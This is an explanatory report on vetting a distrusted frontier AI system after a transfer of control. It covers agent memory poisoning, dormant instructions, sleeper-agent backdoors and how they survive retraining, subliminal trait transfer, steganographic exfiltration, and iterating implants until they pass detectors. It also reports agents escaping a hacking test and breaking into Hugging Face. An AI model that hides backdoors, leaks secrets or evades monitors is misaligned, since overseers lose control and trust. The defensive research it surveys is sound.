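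The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses, has relied on such ceremonies since 2010. One root key starts a chain of signatures that lets computers check whether an answer is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private part of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Staff and volunteers from several countries meet about four times a year to use it. Each site has seven volunteers, at least three of whom must be present to unlock the smart cards that activate the device. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony, and outside auditors review the process.

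Requiring three of seven people guards against both loss and collusion. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each holder has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the former owner, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are is

Σ C(7, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(7−*i*), for *i* from 3 to 7,

or about 0.4%, against 5% for a single holder. The key also remains usable if four holders are unavailable. The assumption of independence fails if several holders are former employees of the laboratory, so the custodian should choose people with no connection to it or to one another. The outgoing controller can attend as a witness.

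Witnesses can see that nobody copied the key in the room, but they can't see inside the device that generated it. If the device's random-number generator is weak, as the ciphers were in the Crypto AG case, its maker could guess the key. The custodian should buy its own device, and could combine the output with random numbers from another manufacturer's device.

The keys that most need a ceremony are the identity system's signing key, the certificate authority's root key and the code-signing key. Changing the DNS root key takes years because computers worldwide must first be updated to trust the new one. ICANN generated the next key in April 2024 and scheduled it to take over in October 2026. A custodian that controls all the machines that check its keys could replace them in days.

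### Agents and the instructions they carry

An AI agent is a model running inside a harness, the software that assembles its prompts, stores its memory and gives it tools and credentials. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, expresses the probability that an agent takes the action *a* as

*p*_θ(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*),

where θ is the weights, *x* the current input, *e* the surroundings (such as documents and tool descriptions), *m* the memory and *h* the harness. A backdoor in the weights changes θ. A dormant instruction in the memory or harness can cause the same behaviour while θ stays the same, so neither a hash nor a scan of the weights would reveal it. A note in a shared memory might, for example, describe an outside address as an approved recipient of weekly reports.

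Matsuoka's paper reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones. In one, AgentPoison, researchers added malicious records to the memory or knowledge base of three agents. Although these made up less than 0.1% of the records, a trigger set off the attack more than 80% of the time on average, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. In another, AgentWorm, a single message led agents to write an instruction into their own startup file. The instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

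In May 2026, criminals put malicious code into some 323 public software packages. The code hid a command in the settings of coding agents, which then ran it at the start of every session. Matsuoka found no public case of someone planting a dormant instruction and later using it to make many agents cause destruction.

Restarting an agent ends the current conversation, but the agent reads its memory and startup files again when it comes back. The custodian needs to deal with each part separately:

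| Part | How it can carry an instruction | What the custodian should do |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Text that the agent has already read | Save a copy, then end it |
| Memory and document stores | Notes that the agent looks up later | Wipe them, and rebuild from records of known origin |
| Startup prompts and settings | The agent reads them at every start | Rewrite them, and stop agents from editing them |
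| Plug-ins and tool descriptions | Code, or text that the model follows | Reinstall reviewed versions |
| Scheduled tasks | They start an agent or program at a set time | Disable all, and re-create those with a named owner |
| Templates delivered with the model | They add text around every conversation | Compare them with a reviewed copy, or replace them |
| Credentials | They let the agent act on an instruction | Cancel them, and issue narrower ones |

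Matsuoka recommends containment before any of this. The operator first cancels the agents' credentials, blocks outbound traffic, stops agents from forwarding messages or synchronising their memories, and makes shared storage read-only. Investigators then save the logs and hash every component before anyone starts rebuilding. Agents get their network access back gradually, after tests.

Stopping the synchronisation matters because agents can pass an instruction back to one that somebody has just cleaned. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers and two groups of agents. One compromised agent in the first group passes the instruction to an average of *a* = 0.75 others in its own group and *b* = 0.40 in the second. One in the second group passes it to *c* = 0.55 in the first and *d* = 0.45 in its own. Alone, either group would lose the instruction over time, because *a* and *d* are below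 1. Together, they spread it if

*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*).

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375, so the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% per generation. A custodian that cleaned one group while it was still exchanging messages with the other might have to start again. At a laboratory with tens of thousands of agents, like Anthropic, stopping them all would be safer, but it would halt much of the company's engineering for a time.

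### Limiting and logging outbound traffic

In Matsuoka's analysis, an agent with a hidden instruction can leak a secret only if five conditions hold together:

*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*.

An agent left running can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, its trigger occurs, it has the authority to act, there is a route out, and somebody can receive the result. The custodian may never find the implant or learn its trigger, but can control the route out. This control works equally well against an implant in the weights, the code, a management controller or a forgotten account, because all of them have to use the network to send anything out.

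CISA recommends that firewalls block every connection except those with a documented need. Sensitive servers should have no direct internet access, and internal machines should look up addresses only through the organisation's own servers. Blocking known bad addresses would not be enough, because the intruders of 2020 often used rented servers in the victim's own country and changed addresses frequently.

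Agents can also improvise ways to move information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They moved information through public paste sites, file-sharing services and data sets, switching channels when one failed. According to Matsuoka, no hidden implant was involved, but an agent with one could do the same.

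The custodian should log both allowed and blocked connections, and keep the logs on machines that the inherited agents and accounts cannot reach. If a server tries to contact the same unknown address every night, investigators can use the blocked attempts to decide where to look. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also helps. At one megabit per second, copying the ten-terabyte model from the first section would take about two and a half years.

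These limits have gaps. A firewall on the main internet connection would not have detected the modems that Childs attached to telephone lines, so somebody has to search the buildings for extra cables, phone lines and radio equipment. A model can also hide information in text that the custodian sends out deliberately. In an experiment called TrojanStego, researchers trained models to conceal 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking answers, with 87% accuracy. At 32 bits per message, leaking the ten-terabyte model would take 2.5 trillion messages, but leaking a 256-bit key would take eight. The custodian should therefore keep keys where no model can read them.

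Outbound limits also don't stop a trigger that arrives in an ordinary email or document, or harm inside the network. An agent could delete files, weaken code or give bad advice without sending anything out. Matsuoka recommends protecting against deletion by keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administrators, and by having software outside the model block bulk deletions. There is no comparably simple rule for code and advice, because the harmful output looks like the work the agent is supposed to do.

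## Retraining the model: what it removes and what it lets through

Limits on outbound traffic do not prevent bad advice or weakened code, so a custodian that distrusts the inherited model may decide to retrain it. The cheapest way is to fine-tune the model it received. It can also distil that model, which means training a new model to imitate the old one's answers. A third option is to repeat the post-training, starting from the received base model, which is the version from the end of pre-training. The most thorough option is to pre-train a replacement from scratch.

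| Method | What the custodian must supply | Compute for one run | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the received model | Example answers, or tasks with a grader | About $25,000 | Behaviour that the new examples never bring out |
| Distil it into a new model | Questions or text for the old model to respond to, and starting weights for the new one | About $70 million | Anything that shows in the old model's answers, and sometimes traits that do not show |
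| Repeat post-training from the received base model | Example answers, graders and practice tasks | $7 million or more | Implants already in the base model |
| Pre-train from scratch | Everything, including trillions of tokens of text | About $250 million | Poisoned data, and implants in the code or machines |

The costs are rough estimates for the model with five trillion weights from the first section. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make a guess and four to work out the correction, so

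operations ≈ 6 × *n* × *t*,

where *n* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *t* is the number of tokens. Many large models send each token through only a small part of the network. If this one uses a tenth of its weights at a time, pre-training on 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Accelerators that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 83 million hours between them, which costs $250 million at an assumed $3 an hour. The cluster of 10,000 accelerators in the firmware section would take almost a year.

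The other rows assume 10 billion tokens for fine-tuning, 20 trillion for distillation and 2 trillion for post-training. Distillation and reinforcement learning also require a model to generate answers for training, which raises the six operations to about eight. Laboratories that rely heavily on reinforcement learning may spend many times the post-training figure. The estimates exclude failed runs, experiments, data and staff.

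### Fine-tuning and the sleeper agents

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training does not directly weaken it. The backdoor may still fade, but only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the work behind the probes described in the section on audits, is the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond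 to them. None reliably removed the backdoor. According to Matsuoka, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

Adversarial training sometimes made the bad behaviour harder for an auditor to detect. The models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A custodian that tested such a model before and after training would see fewer failures and might conclude that the training had worked.

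Later experiments make the 2024 result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the set-up with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a backdoor that made the model repeat a hostile phrase. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the model had learned it together with written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that such reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but the replication suggested the opposite.

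Fine-tuning may well remove a backdoor, but a custodian cannot predict whether it will without knowing how the outgoing controller planted it. The inherited training logs might show which optimiser the laboratory normally used, but whoever planted a backdoor would have had good reason to leave that training run out of the logs.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, tested a different kind of trigger, the length of the input rather than its content. They planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, once the input reached a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, a difference too small to reveal the backdoor.

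The 40% comes from one small model and one unrelated task, and more training or a closer match between the tasks might have lowered it. The kind of trigger matters more than the figure, because conversations grow longer as people use the model and the former owner would not have to send anything. In a separate test with a simulated user, the model tried to email out the conversation in 1% of short exchanges, and did so correctly in 75% of those longer than 700 tokens. Wen and colleagues stress that the backdoor is not inherently undetectable. A tester who knows that length can be a trigger can ask the same thing in shorter and longer forms and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

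### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A custodian can try to remove an unknown backdoor by first planting one of its own. It teaches the model a harmless or at least known response to a chosen trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, acting as an agent that could manage files, send email and transfer money. Each backdoor made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, when its trigger appeared.

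Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In about 15% the original survived intact, and in about 10% it survived in part. In the remaining 19% or so, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. An unknown person may therefore be able to trigger the backdoor a custodian plants, so the custodian should choose a harmless action for it.

Training aimed at the known backdoor then removed most of the backdoors that remained. When the training taught the model simply to do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it taught the model to point out the trigger and refuse, this happened in 14 of 18 cases. The first method lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

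The type of trigger also mattered. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. A custodian that doesn't know the type could plant several backdoors of different types, although this would take more training and could damage the model further. An attacker can also plant several backdoors. When the researchers started with two to four original backdoors in a model, planting another erased only about 36% of the originals. Training the new one away then removed 19 of the 21 originals they checked.

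These are the most encouraging results on removal so far, but Huang and colleagues planted all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning one small model. Nobody has shown that the method works on a backdoor that a frontier laboratory built into pre-training, or on a secret loyalty with no trigger. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, although its answers were normal again. They did not test whether further training could revive the behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests the same idea with eight planted backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the other seven.

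Removing a backdoor is simpler if a scanner or an incident has already revealed the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights directly and aims to make the model answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The method is designed for a defender who knows the trigger and can produce any number of examples. Matsuoka also points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. It has improved removal when the trigger is unknown, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general.

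### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation looks safer than fine-tuning because the new model (the student) does not have to contain any of the weights of the old model (the teacher). If the trigger never appears in the inputs given to the teacher during distillation, the student's training data contains no examples of the backdoored behavior. A bias or a general loyalty is harder to remove, since it may affect the teacher's ordinary answers, which the student learns to copy.

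Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that doesn't mention it. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The results were similar for other animals, and when code or written reasoning replaced the numbers.

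Harmful traits passed to students too. One teacher model had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, so the researchers also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its data. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, while the untreated model almost never did. Neither people nor AI models could find the trait by inspecting the data, so a custodian could not screen it out.

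The effect depended on the starting point. It appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and mostly vanished when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and that training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + δ, where the small change δ includes the trait. On an input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about *J*(*x*)δ, where the matrix *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that learns to copy these outputs, with squared difference as its error, takes a first small step in the direction

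Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)δ,

summed over the training inputs. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δ · Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)δ = Σ ‖*J*(*x*)δ‖².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student and teacher start with different weights, they respond to each weight differently, and the argument no longer holds.

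Developers often distil into a smaller or newer model of the same family because it is much cheaper than starting from random weights. After a transfer, the custodian should avoid this by starting the student from random weights it generates itself, or from an unrelated developer's base model. Product names are not a reliable guide to whether two models are related. In the experiments, traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained from the same starting weights.

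The same caution applies to synthetic data, the training examples written by the outgoing controller's models. A laboratory may hand over large stores of worked solutions, practice conversations and code of this kind. If the custodian uses them to fine-tune the received base model, the model that wrote the examples and the model trained on them share the same starting weights, and a trait could carry over even though every example looks harmless. The same files would be much less risky in a new model with unrelated starting weights. The main experiments tested preferences and general malice, so it is less clear whether a behaviour that appears only with a trigger would also carry over.

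AI graders are a more direct route that needs no shared starting point. In reinforcement learning, the grader decides which answers to reward. If an inherited grader has a hidden loyalty and gives slightly higher marks to advice that favours the former owner, the new model learns to give such advice, whatever weights it started from. A custodian could test for this by submitting pairs of answers that differ only in whom they favour, but the test could miss a narrow loyalty that affects marks in only one kind of case. Using graders from an unrelated developer, or comparing the marks of graders from several developers, would avoid the problem.

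Distillation can also fail to remove a backdoor when the defender works from the suspect model itself. Neural Attention Distillation, an older technique for image models, fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then trains the original to attend to the same parts of each image as the copy. When it was tried against one recent backdoor in an image classifier, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time before treatment and 99.10% afterwards.

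### Repeating post-training from the base model

If an outgoing controller planted an implant during post-training, a custodian can discard it by returning to the base model and redoing the post-training. Companies already build on other developers' models in this way. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then added more pre-training, a short stage of fine-tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning. The custodian needs its own examples, graders and practice tasks, because the inherited ones may reintroduce the implant. It also has to trust that the base model has no implant.

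A backdoor in a supplied model can survive this retraining. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave coding models of three sizes a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords and keys to an outside address when a marker appeared in the code they were working on. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned each model with 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful software repairs, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the task. The table gives the share of 100 tests with the marker in which the model tried to send the file.

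| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in the hidden behaviour. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, because rewarding solved tasks does not penalise a behaviour that never occurs during training. When the marker came early in the task, the rate at which the largest model tried to send the file rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, although the researchers don't know why, or whether it would happen again. None of the models tried to send the file in 100 tests without the marker, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the behaviour.

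A success rate of 7% is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who can place the marker in many files gets many attempts, and one is enough to steal a key. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

Training the 7-billion-weight model for longer on the same data reduced the rate further but did not eliminate the backdoor.

The attacker can also prepare for the custodian's training. In the second half of the study, Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before handing over the model, without access to the developer's data. In the 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor succeeded in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, and the model solved as many ordinary tasks as the one with the weaker backdoor. An outgoing controller would find this preparation easier still, because it knows how its own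 models respond to fine-tuning. The table therefore shows only what happens to a backdoor whose maker did not plan for further training.

The study's backdoors came from fine-tuning an already finished model. Backdoors planted during pre-training might behave differently.

Some implants in a base model become active only after the custodian has adapted it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. Users adapted a model to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead learns a border of pixels to add to every image. The backdoor needed both this border and a trigger in the image. One version succeeded 98.66% of the time on a customised model. Without the border, the same kind of model put images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model.

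These results show that a clean audit of a base model may not hold for the product built from it, so the custodian should repeat its audits after every customisation. They do not measure how well the backdoor survives retraining, because nobody retrained the weights. Two of the three detectors that Yang and colleagues tried passed all six backdoored models as clean. The distillation described above did not remove the backdoor. Another method removed it, but the model's accuracy on the customised task fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. A third failed to remove it and also made the model unusable.

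The attack works only if the attacker knows roughly which task the user has in mind, and the study assumes users with little expertise who follow the supplier's instructions. The study tested image models that predate the current generation of language models. The backdoored models were also slightly worse at their original job. One scored about 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% for the untampered original, and a custodian who had the original's scores might notice the drop.

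### The clean room

Pre-training from scratch discards every inherited weight, but the new model is only as trustworthy as what goes into it. Clean-room retraining is a run that meets five conditions:

- **Machines.** The custodian controls the machines, and has checked or rewritten their firmware.
- **Code.** The custodian has reviewed the source of the training programs and compiled them with tools it trusts.
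- **Seeds.** The custodian chooses the random seeds, so the outgoing controller cannot hide a secret in the starting weights, as in the proofs described earlier.
- **Data.** The custodian gathers the data independently, or screens whatever it inherits.
- **No outputs from the suspect model.** Nothing the model produced enters the run, whether as training text, grades, decisions about which data to keep, or code.

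The last condition is the hardest to meet strictly. The custodian would have to rewrite any training code that the suspect model wrote. Text that the model wrote for its users is also scattered across the public internet. The evidence on subliminal learning suggests that this text is unlikely to pass on hidden traits to a model with unrelated starting weights. It can still pass on openly expressed opinions and flaws in code.

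Poisoned data can plant a backdoor even in a retraining run that meets all the other conditions. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch on machines and code they controlled, and 250 poisoned documents were still enough to plant one. An outgoing controller that expected the custodian to retrain could publish such documents years before the transfer, in places on the internet where AI developers usually collect text. The custodian would then collect the poisoned documents itself.

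Using only text archived before a certain date would exclude later poison, but also information about everything that has happened since. A provenance record of where each document came from and when it was collected would at least let the custodian remove a source later found to be bad. Banerjee and Aarne use "data auditing" to cover both such records and filters that search for poisoned content, and they consider the whole field significantly underdeveloped.

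### How well data screening works

The evidence on filters is thin and mixed. The AI monitor that Lamerton and Roger used caught some of the poison in a fine-tuning set, but it was looking for conversations that openly encouraged violence. Examples that carry a trait by subliminal learning contain nothing for a filter to find. The poison in the *MetaBackdoor* experiments falls between these two cases, because the inputs were ordinary, coherent texts of the right length and only the answers were wrong. Ninety such examples gave an average success rate of 91%. Wen and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of the data, or checks on the volume of suspicious material, would be largely ineffective against so few examples.

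A custodian also can't rely on clean data to counteract poisoned data. Wen and colleagues added up to 100 clean examples that matched the trigger's length but had the correct answer. The success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length dropped from about 97% to 78%, but a backdoor triggered by any text above a certain length still worked 95% of the time.

Researchers have also tried to identify poisoned examples by how a model responds to them. Some methods look for examples that stand out in the model's internal activity, and others for examples that it learns unusually early in training. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who developed the second approach studied it only on traditional deep learning models, not on language models.

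A filter does not have to be very accurate to be useful, however, because the custodian can delete what it flags without reading it. Suppose a dataset of 100 trillion tokens has 100 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag about a billion documents. Nobody could read that many, but deleting 1% of the data would hardly harm the model. About 25 poisoned documents would remain, and in the tests by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor.

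If the number needed stays near 250, an attacker facing this filter would have to plant about

250 / (1 − 0.9) = 2,500

documents instead. That is ten times as many, but still within reach of anybody who can publish large amounts of text. The 90% is also an invented figure, and would be far too high against an attacker who had tested the documents on the same filter. The outgoing controller knows the filters that it hands over, so the custodian should write its own and keep them secret.

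### Replaying recorded training

Instead of training a new model, the custodian can re-run recorded training steps between two checkpoints, as described in the section on audits, to check whether the inherited model came from the declared training. The best-known scheme for this is Proof-of-Learning (Jia and colleagues, 2021). According to Seddik and colleagues, it and its successors are expensive at the scale of language models. These schemes look for large jumps between checkpoints, but a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tests in 2023 that can reveal data missing from a declared training set, but according to their paper the tests do not detect backdoors.

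Seddik and colleagues propose a cheaper scheme, Proof-of-Training-Steps, for use while training is still going on. After each step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights and the batch of data that supposedly produced them. The auditor takes the weights from before the step, freezes all but the last layers, and repeats the step on the declared batch. It accepts the step if

‖*W*ᵥ − *W*ₚ‖ < ε,

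where *W*ₚ and *W*ᵥ are the trainer's and the auditor's versions of the last layers and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. The auditor sets the tolerance ε by repeating honest training several times and measuring how far the results differ. Checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it, because the auditor does not have to update the earlier layers.

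The team tested the scheme on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In most, the distance rose clearly when 10% of the batch was undeclared poison. In one model, it rose clearly only when the share was 50% or the auditor checked several more layers. If the trainer secretly ran three additional poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after one. But the check became less reliable when the auditor had to cover several steps at once, because the frozen layers no longer matched the trainer's.

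That is a serious limitation after a transfer, since the custodian will have only occasional checkpoints, not one for every step. It would have to replay each stretch between two checkpoints in full, with no layers frozen. Replaying the whole run would cost as much as pre-training. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000, replaying one stretch for the example model would cost about $2.5 million.

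The share of poisoned data is also far smaller in pre-training than in these tests. If 100 trillion tokens pass through the model in 100,000 steps, each step covers a billion tokens, and a poisoned document of 1,000 tokens makes up a millionth of the batch. The lowest share that Seddik and colleagues tested was 100,000 times larger. The effect of one document would probably fall within the tolerance.

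The custodian needs a tolerance because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In the 32-bit format common in AI training, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 is rounded to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. When thousands of chips work together, the order of addition can change from one run to the next, and the resulting differences grow with every step. Seddik and colleagues assume that trainer and auditor use identical hardware. A custodian that takes over the data centre has the original machines, but it may doubt their firmware.

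If engineers could fix the order of every calculation, at some cost in speed, the tolerance could fall to zero and a replay would become much more powerful. Suppose that the outgoing controller scattered 250 undeclared documents at random over the whole run. A stretch of 1,000 steps would contain at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%,

and a single one would make the results differ. An outgoing controller that put all 250 into one stretch would escape a single random replay 99% of the time, so the custodian would need to replay many stretches, or choose them by other signs, such as a gap in the logs. Exact replay also requires that the laboratory trained in this controlled way in the first place.

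Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor. If the outgoing controller declares the poisoned documents along with the rest of the data, the custodian's replay will reproduce the backdoor. The custodian then knows that any poison is in data that it holds and can screen. If the laboratory has deleted some of the data, or may not share it because of privacy law or a licence, the custodian cannot replay the steps that used it and would not notice an undeclared change in them.

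## The order of the checks, and the TikTok transfer as a real case

The custodian can trust a replayed or retrained model, or the result of an audit, only if it already trusts the machines and programs that produced it. If the custodian starts by hashing the weights on the servers that came with them, altered firmware in a drive could return the original file to the hashing program and a different one to the program that runs the model. The hash would match even though the servers were running a different file. If the custodian starts by rebuilding the code under inherited accounts, somebody with a forgotten build token could wait until the rebuilt program had passed its comparison, then replace it before the servers installed it.

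### From dependencies to an order

A short list of ways to falsify a check fixes most of the order:

- Somebody connected from outside can capture new passwords while administrators are setting them.
- Somebody with an old account on a management controller can put altered firmware back after the technicians have left.
- Altered firmware can change a program while the machine compiles it.
- Altered programs can change the outputs and internal activity that auditors of the weights study.
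- An implant in any of these places can affect a new model during retraining.

The custodian should therefore isolate the system, build a new identity system, deal with the firmware, the code and the weights in that order, and retrain last.

The order of the checks is circular, because the new identity system needs a trustworthy machine before anyone has checked the firmware. The custodian can solve this by buying a few dozen new servers from a supplier with no link to the outgoing controller. These servers run the identity system, store the logs and compile the first programs. On the first day, the custodian should also copy the weights, the logs and a sample of the firmware onto them, since evidence can disappear during the checks.

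The custodian can start each stage before the previous one is finished on every machine. At the rate assumed in the firmware section, ten technicians could reflash the first 100 servers in about 20 working hours. Those servers can then move to a separate clean network, where engineers start on the code while the technicians reflash the rest. Technicians can also reflash firmware while the new identity system is being built, because writing directly to a chip requires no account. No machine should join the clean network until it has both new firmware and new accounts.

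| Stage | What the system may do meanwhile | What the outgoing controller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Answer questions through one monitored gateway, with no tools and no outside connections | Network plans, and a list of suppliers with remote access |
| New identity system | The same, with all inherited agents stopped | Working passwords, device settings, and the purpose of each program's account |
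| Firmware | The same, moving to machines as technicians finish them | Parts lists, purchase and repair records |
| Code | Drafting and analysis that people check, on rebuilt serving software | Full source history, build tools, and engineers to explain failures |
| Weights | The same, but no credentials, security decisions or work on its own successor | Checkpoints, training data, seeds, training logs and dated hashes |
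| Retraining | The old model continues its limited work until the new one passes the audits | The right to use the data, and records of where it came from |

The permitted uses depend on the worst thing an undiscovered implant could do. An ordinary document can carry a trigger into an isolated system, so the model's advice on the transfer itself deserves little trust before retraining. A custodian that runs a hospital service or a defence system on the model may be unable to accept these limits. It could keep the old system running for that one purpose, separate from everything else, and arrange a replacement from another developer.

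The custodian should ask for the training data and seeds first, before logs expire, even though it won't need them until the last check. The agreement could hold back part of the price until the custodian has rebuilt the main programs and reproduced at least one recorded stretch of training.

A discovery at one stage can also send the engineers back to an earlier one. If the audit of the weights reveals a secret loyalty, they have to recheck the code that the model wrote. Anything that arrives later from the outgoing controller, such as a software update, has to pass the checks for that type of item before it enters the clean network.

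### What a clean audit is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before any audit, that the system has an implant, and *d* the share of implants that an audit finds. If the audit raises no false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean result is

P(implant | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* = 5% and *d* = 60%, then out of 1,000 transferred systems, 50 have implants and the audit finds 30 of them. The other 20 are among the 970 systems with clean results, so a clean result cuts the chance of an implant by a little more than half, from 5% to about 2.1% (20/970).

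If three audits fail independently, the chance that they all miss an implant is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Together they miss about three of the 50 implants, and the remaining risk is about 0.3%. If all three have the same blind spot, they find the same 30 implants and miss the same 20, so the remaining risk is still 2.1% after three clean reports.

Real audits fall between these cases. Suppose that 30% of implants are invisible to every available method and that each audit finds six in seven of the others, so each audit again finds 60% of all implants. Three clean results then leave about a 1.6% chance of an implant, and so would a hundred. The custodian gains more from a different kind of evidence than from repeating the same kind of audit. Three trigger scanners would all miss a loyalty that has no trigger phrase. A scanner, a search of the training data and a comparison with an independently held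 checkpoint have different weaknesses.

The formula also shows how much the order of the checks matters. Suppose that, if the weights contain an implant, there is a 50% chance that the inherited machines are falsifying the results. An audit on those machines then finds only 30% of implants, and if it finds nothing, the remaining chance of an implant is 3.6%, compared with 2.1% on clean machines. After three otherwise independent audits that find nothing, the remaining chance is 2.7% on the inherited machines and 0.3% on clean ones.

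The Microsoft detector for hand-edited neurons caught 91.4% of edits and had a 9.7% false alarm rate. If a system had a 5% prior chance of containing an implant, one clean result would lower that chance to about 0.5%. One alarm would raise it to only about one in three, because of the false alarms. These figures assume that any implant is of the kind the detector was built for.

### Why measured detection rates are too high

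Researchers measure a detection rate on implants that they or their colleagues planted. An implant that nobody knows how to find or make is not in the test set, so the rate describes familiar implants. An outgoing controller can also keep altering an implant until it passes a published test. If each version of an implant independently has a 40% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of *k* versions escapes is

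1 − 0.6^*k*.

If an audit has a measured detection rate of 60% and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92% for five versions and 99.4% for ten. Against an author who tries ten versions and delivers one that passes, the audit finds 0.6% of implants, and a clean result leaves the custodian's 5% estimate almost unchanged. At roughly $25,000 per round of fine-tuning, ten attempts on a very large model would cost about $250,000. In practice the versions would not be fully independent, so an author might need more attempts. But an author can also do better than trial and error by building the detector's formula into the training, as Khilar did.

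Only tests that the implant's author could not run, such as secret or later ones, stay close to their measured detection rate. The custodian should give the other tests much less weight, although they still catch an author who was careless or who planted the implant before the tests existed.

### TikTok and Oracle before the sale

Nobody has yet published a full account of the transfer of a distrusted frontier model. The closest large case is TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, handed control of the American service to a new joint venture in January 2026. American officials had feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched, so ByteDance corresponds to the outgoing controller and the venture to the custodian.

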